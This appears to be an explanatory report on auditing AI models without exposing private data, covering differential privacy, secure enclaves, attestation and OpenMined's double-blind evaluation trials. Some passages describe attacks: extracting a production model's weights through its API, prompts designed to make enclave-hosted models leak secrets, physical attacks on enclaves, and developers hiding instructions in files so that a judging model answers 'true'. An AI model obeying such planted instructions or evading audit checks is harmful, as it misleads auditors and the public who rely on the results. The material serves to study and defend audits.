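|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator only a summary. "Subtilis" probably did best because people write it in fewer ways.

The search was meant to determine whether the training set contains information about this organism. It can support a "yes", because someone can open the flagged documents and check, but it is much weaker support for a "no". If a training set contained a single relevant document about influenza, a search with a recall of 0.57 would miss it about 43% of the time. EleutherAI points out that large models can learn from only a few documents, so such a miss could matter.

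EleutherAI could calculate these scores because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know, and the auditor couldn't read the documents to find out. EleutherAI therefore recommends that auditors measure how well a method works on their own data before they run it on someone else's.

### The developer reads the auditor's code

The developer has to review the auditor's program because any program that can read the records can also return them, even by accident. An error message might print the record that caused the error, or a table of summary statistics might include the highest income, which belongs to one person.

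Unfortunately, the developer also learns from the review what the auditor is testing and how. This is a minor problem in the lender's case, where the metric is easy to guess. It is much more serious if an auditor wants to ask a chatbot secret questions, because the questions have to be in the program or in a file on the developer's server. The original version of the lender's audit has the same problem, because the 1,000 records belong to the auditor, who would have to upload them to the lender.

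The two sides can limit the damage if the lender gives the auditor a hash of its model before reading the program. The lender then can't adjust that model to suit the test without changing the hash, though it will still know the test next time.

Wagh and colleagues propose automating the review. A language model would check each request against the developer's written rules, such as a ban on output that identifies people, so that staff would not have to read every program. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was also developing ways to keep an auditor's code private. (OpenMined has combined PySyft with sealed hardware too, which can hide the auditor's test data from the developer.)

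### How two counts can expose one customer

Even when the auditor sees nothing except totals, the totals themselves can give away a secret. Suppose the auditor knows that Anna is the only customer in group A who was born on 29 February 1960. The lender answers two questions:

- How many customers in group A did the model approve? 310.
- How many customers in group A, leaving out anyone born on 29 February 1960, did it approve? 310.

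Leaving Anna out did not change the answer, so the model must have rejected her. A second answer of 309 would have meant that the model had approved her.

The lender could refuse questions about small groups, but both of these cover about 500 people. Encrypting the log wouldn't help either, because the leak comes from correct answers. A reviewer might notice the odd birthday in the second program, but the same leak can happen unintentionally. If Anna closes her account and the lender repeats the audit a week later, the two reports differ by one person. A trustworthy auditor might still publish both, and anyone who knows that she left can then subtract one from the other.

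### Differential privacy

The noise that differential privacy adds to each answer prevents this. Imana and colleagues give the standard definition. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains one extra person. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a randomised answer. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

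Pr[ *M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ *M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S* ]

The definition applies in both directions, since either dataset can be the one with the extra person. If ε is 0, the answer can't depend on that person, so it is useless. If ε is 1, including the person can make any result at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had approved Anna could then become at most 73% sure after seeing the answer.

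To answer a counting question privately, the lender can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

*f*(*x*) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|)

Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains. Shifting the Laplace curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the most the definition allows.

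With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people. The lender might answer the first question about Anna with 311.2 approvals and the second with 308.9. The difference of 2.3 reveals very little about her, because the noise in the two answers is larger than the effect of any one person.

The noise hardly affects the audit. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the amounts of noise in the two approval counts, the gap changes by (*r*_A − *r*_B)/500. Each has a variance of 2/ε², so the standard deviation of the noise in the gap is

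√(2/ε² + 2/ε²) / 500 = 2/500 = 0.004

The sampling error alone was about 0.0312. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding the noise raises the total error only to 0.0314. The auditor would still report a gap of about 10 points, with almost the same interval around it.

Imana and colleagues give a higher estimate of how many extra people an audit needs. They designed a system in which a social media platform would score how relevant a job advert is to each person on an auditor's list, and return noisy counts of the scores. They proved that about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many, would be enough to make up for the noise. Their figure is much higher partly because their proof covers any ε greater than half the gap the auditor will tolerate. For a tolerance of 10 points, that includes values just above 0.05, which need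 nearly twenty times as much noise as ε = 1. An auditor who can use ε = 1 should need few extra people.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about whole groups. If the model rejects everyone from one postcode, an audit with added noise can still reveal this, and a reader can infer that the model would reject any given resident.

### Repeated questions use up the budget

If the lender answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the auditor could average the answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.14, which is small enough to recover the exact count. Data owners therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε of all answers about the same people.

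Groups that don't overlap can each use the whole budget, as NIST notes, so the lender can count approvals in groups A and B with ε = 1 for both. But if the auditor then asks about the gap among mortgage applicants, and again among people under 30, the questions cover some of the same customers. Ten such answers with ε = 1 could add up to ε = 10 for one customer. The factor in the definition would then be about 22,000, which protects almost nothing. To keep the total at 1, the lender must divide the budget between the questions, and so add more noise to each answer. If every question covers all 1,000 customers, the result is:

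| Number of gaps measured | Noise in each gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.12 |

With eight questions, the noise in each gap is already as large as the sampling error, and with 30 questions it is larger than the gap.

A careful auditor can avoid much of this by asking for one detailed table, for example by group, income and age, in which each customer appears only once. The auditor can then add up the cells however it likes, because calculations on noisy answers don't weaken the protection. The noise builds up as cells are added, but the sum of 30 cells would have noise of only about 8 people, compared with about 42 for each of 30 separate counts that shared the budget.

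Planning ahead is harder when the auditor doesn't know what the data looks like. The LinkedIn researchers needed several requests to find out, and when requests draw on a budget, each look at the real data leaves less of that budget for the audit. Mock data is useful partly because experiments on it don't use any of the budget.

LinkedIn also uses such a budget in a commercial product. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that gives marketers statistics about the site's members and strictly limits what each analyst's results can reveal.

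Somebody has to choose the budget, and NIST says there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness. LinkedIn's data managers chose it for the Christchurch trial. A developer who sets the budget too low, perhaps only out of caution, could hide an embarrassing gap, so the two sides should agree on the figure before the first query.

### Small groups suffer most

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of a group's size, while the effect of the noise shrinks in direct proportion to it. Noise is therefore a much bigger share of the error in small groups. With the same approval rates and ε = 1:

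| Customers in each group | Sampling error | Noise in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.400 |

The noise exceeds the sampling error only when the groups have fewer than ten or so members, and an audit of groups that small would be almost worthless anyway. It becomes a practical problem at larger group sizes if the lender has divided the budget between many questions.

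Small groups also need the most protection. If a branch has five customers from group B and the model rejected all of them, an exact count of zero approvals reveals all five decisions. Gary Howarth, who worked on NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, says that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. An auditor who suspects that a model treats a small minority badly may have to combine data from several branches or years, or ask to examine the records in person under a confidentiality agreement.

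### What answers reveal about the model

The noise protects the customers in the log, but the lender also wants to protect its model. Every answer that depends on the model contains some information about it, and enough answers can reveal parts the lender meant to keep secret.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, demonstrated this on commercial models, using only the probabilities and settings available through the developers' public interfaces. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models and worked out each one's width, the number of values it uses to represent its intermediate results. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The widths were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the widths of the other two models, both versions of GPT-3.5.

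For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole final layer of weights, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that no such attack can remove. This cost less than $20. They estimated that the same attack would cost about $2,000 on one version of GPT-3.5 and $8,000 on the other, but did not carry it out.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing and deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. These defences have a drawback, because customers had legitimate uses for the features involved.

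Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, a small part of a language model. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, but they showed that a developer can give away exact weights without noticing. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model (2024)* describes such attacks as a very active area of research and cites work that recovered a model's decoding algorithm, the procedure it uses to choose each word.

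A small model is much easier to copy. If the lender's model adds up three weighted inputs, an auditor who received the exact scores of three applicants could usually calculate all three weights by solving three equations with three unknowns. Approvals and rejections reveal less, since each is a single yes or no.

Two totals reveal even less. Each is a whole number between 0 and 500, so together they carry at most 18 bits of information, while a computer often uses 32 bits to store a single weight. The lender can therefore release the approval gap with little risk to its model. But if the auditor asks hundreds of questions, particularly about records it chose, the information adds up. A privacy budget for the customers isn't guaranteed to protect the weights, so the lender needs a separate limit on how many questions it will answer about the same model.

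Auditors often want a language model's output probabilities, but Carlini and colleagues' attack gave developers a reason to restrict them. With remote queries, an auditor's program can use the exact probabilities on the developer's server and send back only a final score.

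## Secure enclaves: running the test on sealed hardware

A remote query suits an audit in which the lender already holds the applicants' records. When the auditor holds them, as in the original example, the lender can instead send its model, and the auditor its records, to a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Inside the enclave, a program that both sides have approved runs the model on the records, compares the approval rates, and outputs only the gap between them. Engineers also call an enclave a "trusted execution environment" and the general approach "confidential computing".

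On an ordinary computer, an administrator can copy decrypted data from memory while the program is running. A processor that supports enclaves encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never has, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

### The lender's audit, step by step

Suppose a cloud company hosts the enclave, so that neither the lender nor the auditor owns the computer.

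1. The auditor writes a short program that runs a model on a set of records, counts the approvals in each group and outputs the gap. The lender reads it and agrees to it. Both sides build the program from the same source code and compute its hash.
2. The cloud company's computer loads the program into an enclave. The processor hashes what it has loaded, and the result is the "measurement".
3. The program creates two keys inside the enclave. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside.
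4. The lender and the auditor each send a fresh random number. The chip replies with an attestation, a statement containing the measurement, the public key and the random number, which it signs with a secret key built into the hardware.
5. Each side checks the attestation. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
6. The lender encrypts its model with the enclave's public key and sends it. The auditor does the same with its 1,000 records.
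7. The program decrypts both, runs the model and releases the gap of 10 percentage points, along with a hash of the model and a hash of the records.
8. The enclave shuts down, which erases its memory and its keys.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write a basic attestation as

σ = Sign_sk( Hash(code), nonce )

where *sk* is the chip's secret signing key and the nonce is the random number. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the three checks in step 5. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate, the measurement must match the approved program, and the nonce must be the one just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If an employee of the cloud company had added a line that saved the records to a disk, the measurement would be different and both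 sides would refuse to send anything.

The procedure lets neither side see the other's private data or algorithm, and neither has to rely on a promise not to log. The records still go, in encrypted form, to somebody else's computer, so the auditor should find out whether data protection law counts this as a transfer.

An enclave doesn't control what the approved program outputs. If the program printed every decision, the decisions would leak even though the hardware kept the calculation sealed. Both sides can easily rule this out for a program that outputs one number, but it is much harder when a language model writes the output. Duddu and He had three small language models answer questions about documents that contained some secret details. The models repeated a secret in at most 2% of answers to ordinary questions. When the questions were designed to extract the secrets, two of the models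 revealed them every time and the third did 57% of the time, even though everything ran inside an enclave.

Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced the leaks to about 1%. The check took 8.6 seconds, compared with two or three seconds to produce the answer. They also found few paraphrased secrets, but the same model, Qwen3-8B, both checked the answers and judged the results, so it may have missed the same leaks twice. If an auditor and a developer need only a score, the program should release the score and no text.

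### A certificate that outsiders can check

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an enclave audit for language models that also produces evidence for people who took no part in it. It has three stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer can have an enclave make a compressed copy of its model, by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.
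- **Audit.** The developer and the auditor send the encrypted model, test code and test data to a new enclave, which runs the test and produces a single score. A signed certificate ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and goes into a public log.
- **Use.** When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the certificate. If they differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, the customer receives a signed statement with each answer, linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

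With this design, a rejected loan applicant could check that the auditor tested the same model that rejected them, which they couldn't do if the lender and auditor simply compared hashes. The certificate also helps honest companies, since it would expose a mix-up between two sets of results or the accidental release of the wrong version.

Outsiders see only a hash of the test, so they can't tell from the certificate whether the test was any good. Schnabl and colleagues therefore have the auditor and a regulator agree on the test first. If the audit covers the compressed copy but the developer sells the original, customers also have to accept that the two behave alike. If the test code is secret from the developer, the public software around it has to limit the length of the result, or the code could leak part of the model in the score.

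Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit stage on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and replies to toxic messages (ToxicChat). They repeated the tests without an enclave and on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. A token is a word or part of a word:

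| | Enclave on a processor | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the ordinary processor.) Most of the extra cost came from using a processor for work that suits a GPU. The enclave made the processor only about 10% slower, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. The lower MMLU score is due more to compression than to the enclave, and the enclave and the GPU differed by only one toxic reply in 500.

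The lender's credit model would need none of this computing power, because it only multiplies and adds a few numbers for each applicant. An ordinary processor could score 1,000 applicants in well under a second, with or without an enclave.

### From processors to GPUs

Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the enclave from the processor to the GPU. The processor and GPU encrypt everything they send each other, and each provides its own attestation, so the developer and the auditor have to check both. The largest models need several GPUs, which Schnabl and colleagues described in 2025 as a limit of the technology. Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 397 billion weights across eight Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

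Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. A well-tuned system lost only 1–3% of its speed when answering typical requests, while standard software lost 30–40% because of settings an engineer could change. Training slowed by 10–13%. The arithmetic inside the GPU ran at full speed, and the delays came from communication. Each instruction the processor sent to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and bandwidth between GPUs fell by 10–18%.

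*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on a single H100 rented from Google. Without the protection, the GPU produced 17.7% more tokens per second with a 7-billion-weight model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-weight one. At the second rate, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about twelve. That delay matters little for an occasional audit, though a company serving millions of customers might object to it. Neither study examined whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with.

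Companies can now rent this equipment. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced in June that Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which lets organisations combine data without showing it to one another, fully supports H100 GPUs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in trials of enclave-based audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says a developer could use an enclave to show a regulator that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, but that AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them for this. Regulators and treaty inspectors have to plan for developers that cheat, so they need stronger guarantees than a willing developer and its auditor do.

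### A language model as the witness

A program that counts approvals can't answer some of an auditor's questions, such as whether a developer's code removes personal data before training. Someone has to read the code to find out. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting a language model inside the enclave to read the private files and answer the auditor's questions about them.

The developer first hashes every file, so that the developer can't change one partway through the audit. The auditor then sends a question, and the model in the enclave searches and opens files until it can answer, with a limit of about 50 requests per question. The model may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else. The auditor gets no explanation, and only the developer can decrypt the full record of the model's reasoning.

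The developer also limits the number of questions, to about 40 per session. Each reply is one of four options and so carries at most two bits of information, which gives a maximum of

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

That is far too little information to copy a program, or even a 256-bit encryption key. But the limit applies only to the amount of information, not its importance, so a single "true" could still reveal that a developer trained its model on pirated books. Several sessions would also reveal more than a single session, so the developer needs a limit on the total across sessions too.

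Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as if it were private. For each paper, the system had to answer five larger questions:

1. Does the code do what the paper describes?
2. Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
3. Is the code complete and tested?
4. Is it of production quality or only a prototype?
5. Is its cryptography correct?

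A second language model, on the auditor's side, broke these into 23 to 54 smaller questions per paper. For seven papers, it produced more than 40. Each audit lasted about 20 to 85 minutes.

The system did well on the first two questions. It answered "yes" to 37 of the 42, and when Rowstron checked the other five, its objections seemed correct. The code for StreamBox, for example, lacked the main parts described in the paper. Rowstron then repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each set of code, and the system correctly answered "no" all 42 times, which shows that it can recognise a complete mismatch. Code that departs from its description in one important detail would be a harder test. In one encouraging case, Rowstron ran the system on its own code, and it detected that the limit on questions described in the draft paper was missing.

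The other three questions were about the code alone, so swapping the paper should have made no difference. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. For example, the system first marked the cryptography in a project called NanoFlow as incorrect, then as correct. Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, found no cryptography in NanoFlow.

Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all on these three questions. The roughly 90% agreement is not a reliable measure of the system's accuracy, because both tools used Google's Gemini models and could make the same mistakes. Gemini CLI also had access to the system's answers, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

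The test also did not show that the system keeps information confidential. Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so he simulated one. The model that read the files ran on Google's servers. If the files had contained a real developer's code, Google would have received whatever the model read. Running a capable model on confidential GPUs could solve this.

The harder problem is that both sides have to trust the model that judges. A dishonest developer could hide instructions in its files telling the model to answer "true". Rowstron's main defence is that the signed record would preserve the evidence, which deters cheating but doesn't prevent it. Even with an honest developer, the model could make mistakes that the auditor can't spot without an explanation. The auditor could ask the same question in several ways and test the model beforehand on public code where the answers are known. A willing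 developer could also decrypt the record of a disputed answer and show the auditor the relevant part.

### Who must still be trusted

An enclave replaces trust in the computer's operator with trust in several other people and companies:

| Who | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | A design flaw exposes the enclave's memory, or someone steals a signing key and forges attestations |
| The attestation service, which checks signatures for customers | It accepts a machine that it should reject |
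| Whoever keeps the list of approved programs | The list contains the wrong hash |
| Whoever reads the code | They miss a line that leaks a secret |
| Anyone with physical access to the machine | They attack the hardware directly |

The lender and the auditor can maintain the list of approved programs themselves, since it contains one hash and each can keep a copy. Maintaining the list becomes a problem when the public has to rely on it. Bicakci, who proposes enclaves for AI systems that help assess grant applications, points out that a public agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list for its own system.

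A cloud company that checks attestations from its own machines has a similar conflict. Lugani and Narjala say that Confidential Space customers can use Intel's attestation service instead of Google's. This separates the checker from the host, but if the machine has an Intel processor, the customer then depends on Intel for both the processor and the attestation check.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that outsiders can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra enclave receives the model and the test, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both. A lender and an auditor who mainly want to prevent leaks should use a single enclave, while those who need to convince sceptics may accept the extra risk.

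An attestation has limits even if everyone in the table does their job. Bicakci explains that it can show that the approved model processed the unmodified input, but not that the model made a good decision. In the lender's audit, it would show that the agreed program calculated the gap, but not that the auditor's 1,000 applicants were a fair sample.

### Attacks on enclaves, and the makers' replies

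Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat enclaves. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the processor's enclave. The same team and another group had each already published a physical attack on older hardware.

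The makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans for a fix, for the same reason. That leaves customers to protect the machines. Some other attacks work through software, and makers can often reduce the risk with updates, so the lender and the auditor should check that the attestation shows up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

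Physical attacks matter much less if the host is honest. The cloud company won't attack its own machine, so the attacker would have to be a burglar or a disloyal employee, which is the example CyberInsider gives. That person would need to reach the right machine during the audit, because the enclave's memory is empty afterwards. The lender's audit might take a few minutes. On an ordinary computer, an administrator or a hacker with an administrator's password could copy the records from anywhere in the world.

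The attacks matter more when the audit has to convince outsiders. A regulator who doubts the lender's honesty has little reason to believe an attestation from a machine in the lender's own building, because someone with physical access might have forged it. Hosting the enclave with a company that has no stake in the result makes the attestation more convincing. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a chip, but they take far more computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists several projects that use enclaves to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or safety with less computation.

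### What it takes to check the software

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the approved program, but this is only useful if someone has read that program. Google's Private AI Compute shows how much work this kind of review can take. Phones use the service to send requests to AI models on Google's servers, and Google designed it so that a rogue administrator can't read the requests. It handles the requests on servers in enclaves and runs the models on Google's own specialised chips.

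Google hired NCC Group, a security company, to review the system in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project. They used 21 days to study the overall design, 64 to examine selected parts in detail, and 15 to prepare the public report. They did not review the AMD-based enclave platform underneath.

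They reported 11 problems and rated three as medium risk, four as low risk and four as informational. One of the medium-risk problems was that the timing of requests could, in some conditions, reveal which user had sent them. Google said the large number of users made this difficult in practice.

Even with Google's cooperation, the consultants couldn't check everything. To find out whether the programs would save users' data when they crashed, the consultants had to watch over a shared screen while Google crashed them. No copy of the memory appeared, but Google's engineers could see the programs' error messages, which might have contained private data. Google replied that it automatically removes such data from the messages. An enclave can't protect data that its own software writes to an outside log, so the risk of accidental logging is the same as on an ordinary server.

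Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data if it chose to. They also found that outside auditors could verify the running software only if Google gave them access to its internal systems. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations. An auditor who worries about a rogue Google employee already gets most of what they need from such a system, provided they trust the company's honesty.

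The lender's program is far simpler, and a programmer could probably read it in an afternoon. But the operating system and software libraries it needs also go into the enclave. Rowstron removed everything he could from his enclave's package, including the command line, and it still took up 86.3 megabytes. The lender and the auditor can save effort by building on a package that specialists have already reviewed. Every update will change the measurement, so someone will have to read the changes before the two sides approve the new hash.

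## Trials in which both the model and the test stayed secret

Before two organisations can use an enclave, they must agree on what it will run, and each may want to hide some of its code as well as its data. OpenMined has worked with developers and evaluators on two trials. In 2024, they rehearsed the procedure with a public model and public questions. In the summer of 2026, outside evaluators tested one of Google's commercial models on questions they wanted to keep from Google.

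### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a secret test. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

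Each organisation put its real file and a mock copy on its own PySyft server. The test then went through four stages:

1. A researcher studied the mock copies and used them to write a program that would run the model on the questions.
2. The researcher submitted the program, along with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it could run.
3. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the program and the rules, and signed their approval. They could also check the enclave's attestation for themselves.
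4. Both servers sent their real files to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the program, returned the result to the researcher, deleted what was left and shut down.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should try to shorten the time people spend making decisions, since engineers already knew how to speed up the rest.

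The split between human and computing time would differ in a real audit. Reviewing a program takes about as long for five questions as for 5,000, but running it on 5,000 takes longer, especially with a much larger model. The human share is also probably too low. The participants had no real secrets at stake, so they had little reason to argue, and the 28 minutes seem to leave out the time spent setting up the servers and opening each organisation's firewall to the other machines.

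Later experience supports the general conclusion. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work on OpenMined's software, found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended. People had trouble interpreting the security guarantees and were unsure how the system would enforce their rules. Participants in the 2024 trial had asked for a simpler sign of security, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

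In the trial, the researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which developers usually keep secret. This did no harm because GPT-2's design is public. To hide the design of a commercial model, a developer would have to ask the auditor to approve code that the auditor can't read.

### Google's model and unreleased prompts

By 2026, OpenMined had a partial answer to this problem and partners willing to risk real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied its commercial language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who is first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

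AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute wrote its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

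Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* why the evaluators wanted more than a promise not to log the test. They cite a study that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models. An evaluator could also keep a test secret by running it on a copy of the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights for that purpose alone.

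The evaluators and Google call their method "double-blind evaluation", which may mislead readers who know the term from medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the real drug, so their expectations can't affect the result. Here, the term means that Google can't see the prompts and the evaluators can't see the weights, but AVERI's staff still knew whose model they were grading.

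Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
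5. Both upload their real files and code to the enclave. Each can redact parts of its code, so that the other side won't see them.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the redacted parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

The secrets enter the enclave in step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. This is safe only if the enclave's software runs nothing without both approvals, so both sides need to check the hash carefully in step 3.

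### Approving code with hidden parts

A lender and an auditor can both read the program that counts approvals, because it contains no secrets. The code that runs a large language model, however, would reveal the model's architecture. If Google hides that code, AVERI can't tell whether the code copies the prompts and sends them elsewhere.

Trask and colleagues address this problem with a tool called syft-restrict, which checks that redacted code uses only operations on an approved list. Suppose the lender wants to hide its scoring formula. The formula only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and none of these operations can send a file over the internet. Once syft-restrict confirms that the formula uses only approved operations, the auditor knows that it can't send the applicants' records anywhere, even without seeing the formula.

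The check limits what hidden code can do, but it doesn't show that the code does what it should. The lender's formula might pass even if it came from last year's model, so the two sides still need to compare hashes of the model.

This setup also protects the evaluator better than the developer. Hidden evaluation code could use ordinary arithmetic to encode some of the model's weights in the result. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's list of operations should exclude any that could leak the developer's secrets, but individually harmless operations can leak a secret in combination. A strict limit on the length of the result, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, would be safer. A developer that trusts its auditor to be honest needs this protection only against mistakes.

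In the Gemini trial, the method worked only in part. For it to work fully, Google would have had to rebuild the model's code from open-source operations, which the team considered too much engineering for this project. Some of the code therefore stayed proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that neither it nor the tool could fully check that code.

### What AVERI and Google learned

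The enclave consisted of one H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google Cloud's Confidential Space. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff graded. MLCommons normally uses a group of AI models to grade AILuminate responses. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

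The partners published their method but no safety score, and Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the running time. They report that the enclave's protection reduces computing speed by less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from the trial. The trial is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can agree to work this way with real secrets. The public can learn nothing from it about how safe Gemini is, and very little about the resources a full-sized test would need.

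AVERI received the model's full responses, whereas the auditor in the lender's case would receive a single number. Google gave away little secret information, because any customer can get responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An unreleased model's responses would reveal more. A developer could reduce that risk by having a program inside the enclave grade the responses and release only the score, but then nobody could catch the program's mistakes.

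OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. So Google couldn't check the grading. In an ordinary test, a developer can look at a response the evaluator marked as dangerous and point out that it contains only textbook chemistry. Here, Google would have to accept AVERI's judgement or ask for examples, and each example would reveal a secret prompt, which then couldn't be reused. MLCommons could regrade a sample instead, since it owns the prompts.

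Google faces a similar difficulty if it wants to fix a fault. If AVERI told Google only that the model gave harmful answers about cyberattacks, the test would stay secret, but this wouldn't help Google's engineers much. AVERI could write a few new prompts that cause the same failure, give those to Google, and keep the originals for testing the next model.

### How the two trials compare

| | 2024 | 2026 |
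|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model with secret weights |
| Test | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased MLCommons prompts, and the Singapore institute's private prompts |
| What the developer could see of the test | Mock data and the evaluation program | Neither prompts nor responses, though AVERI gave Google a confidential report |
| What the evaluator could see of the model | The whole architecture | The responses and part of the code |
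| Type of test | Answers to fixed questions | Answers to fixed prompts, which AVERI's staff graded in its run |
| Host of the enclave | Microsoft | Google |
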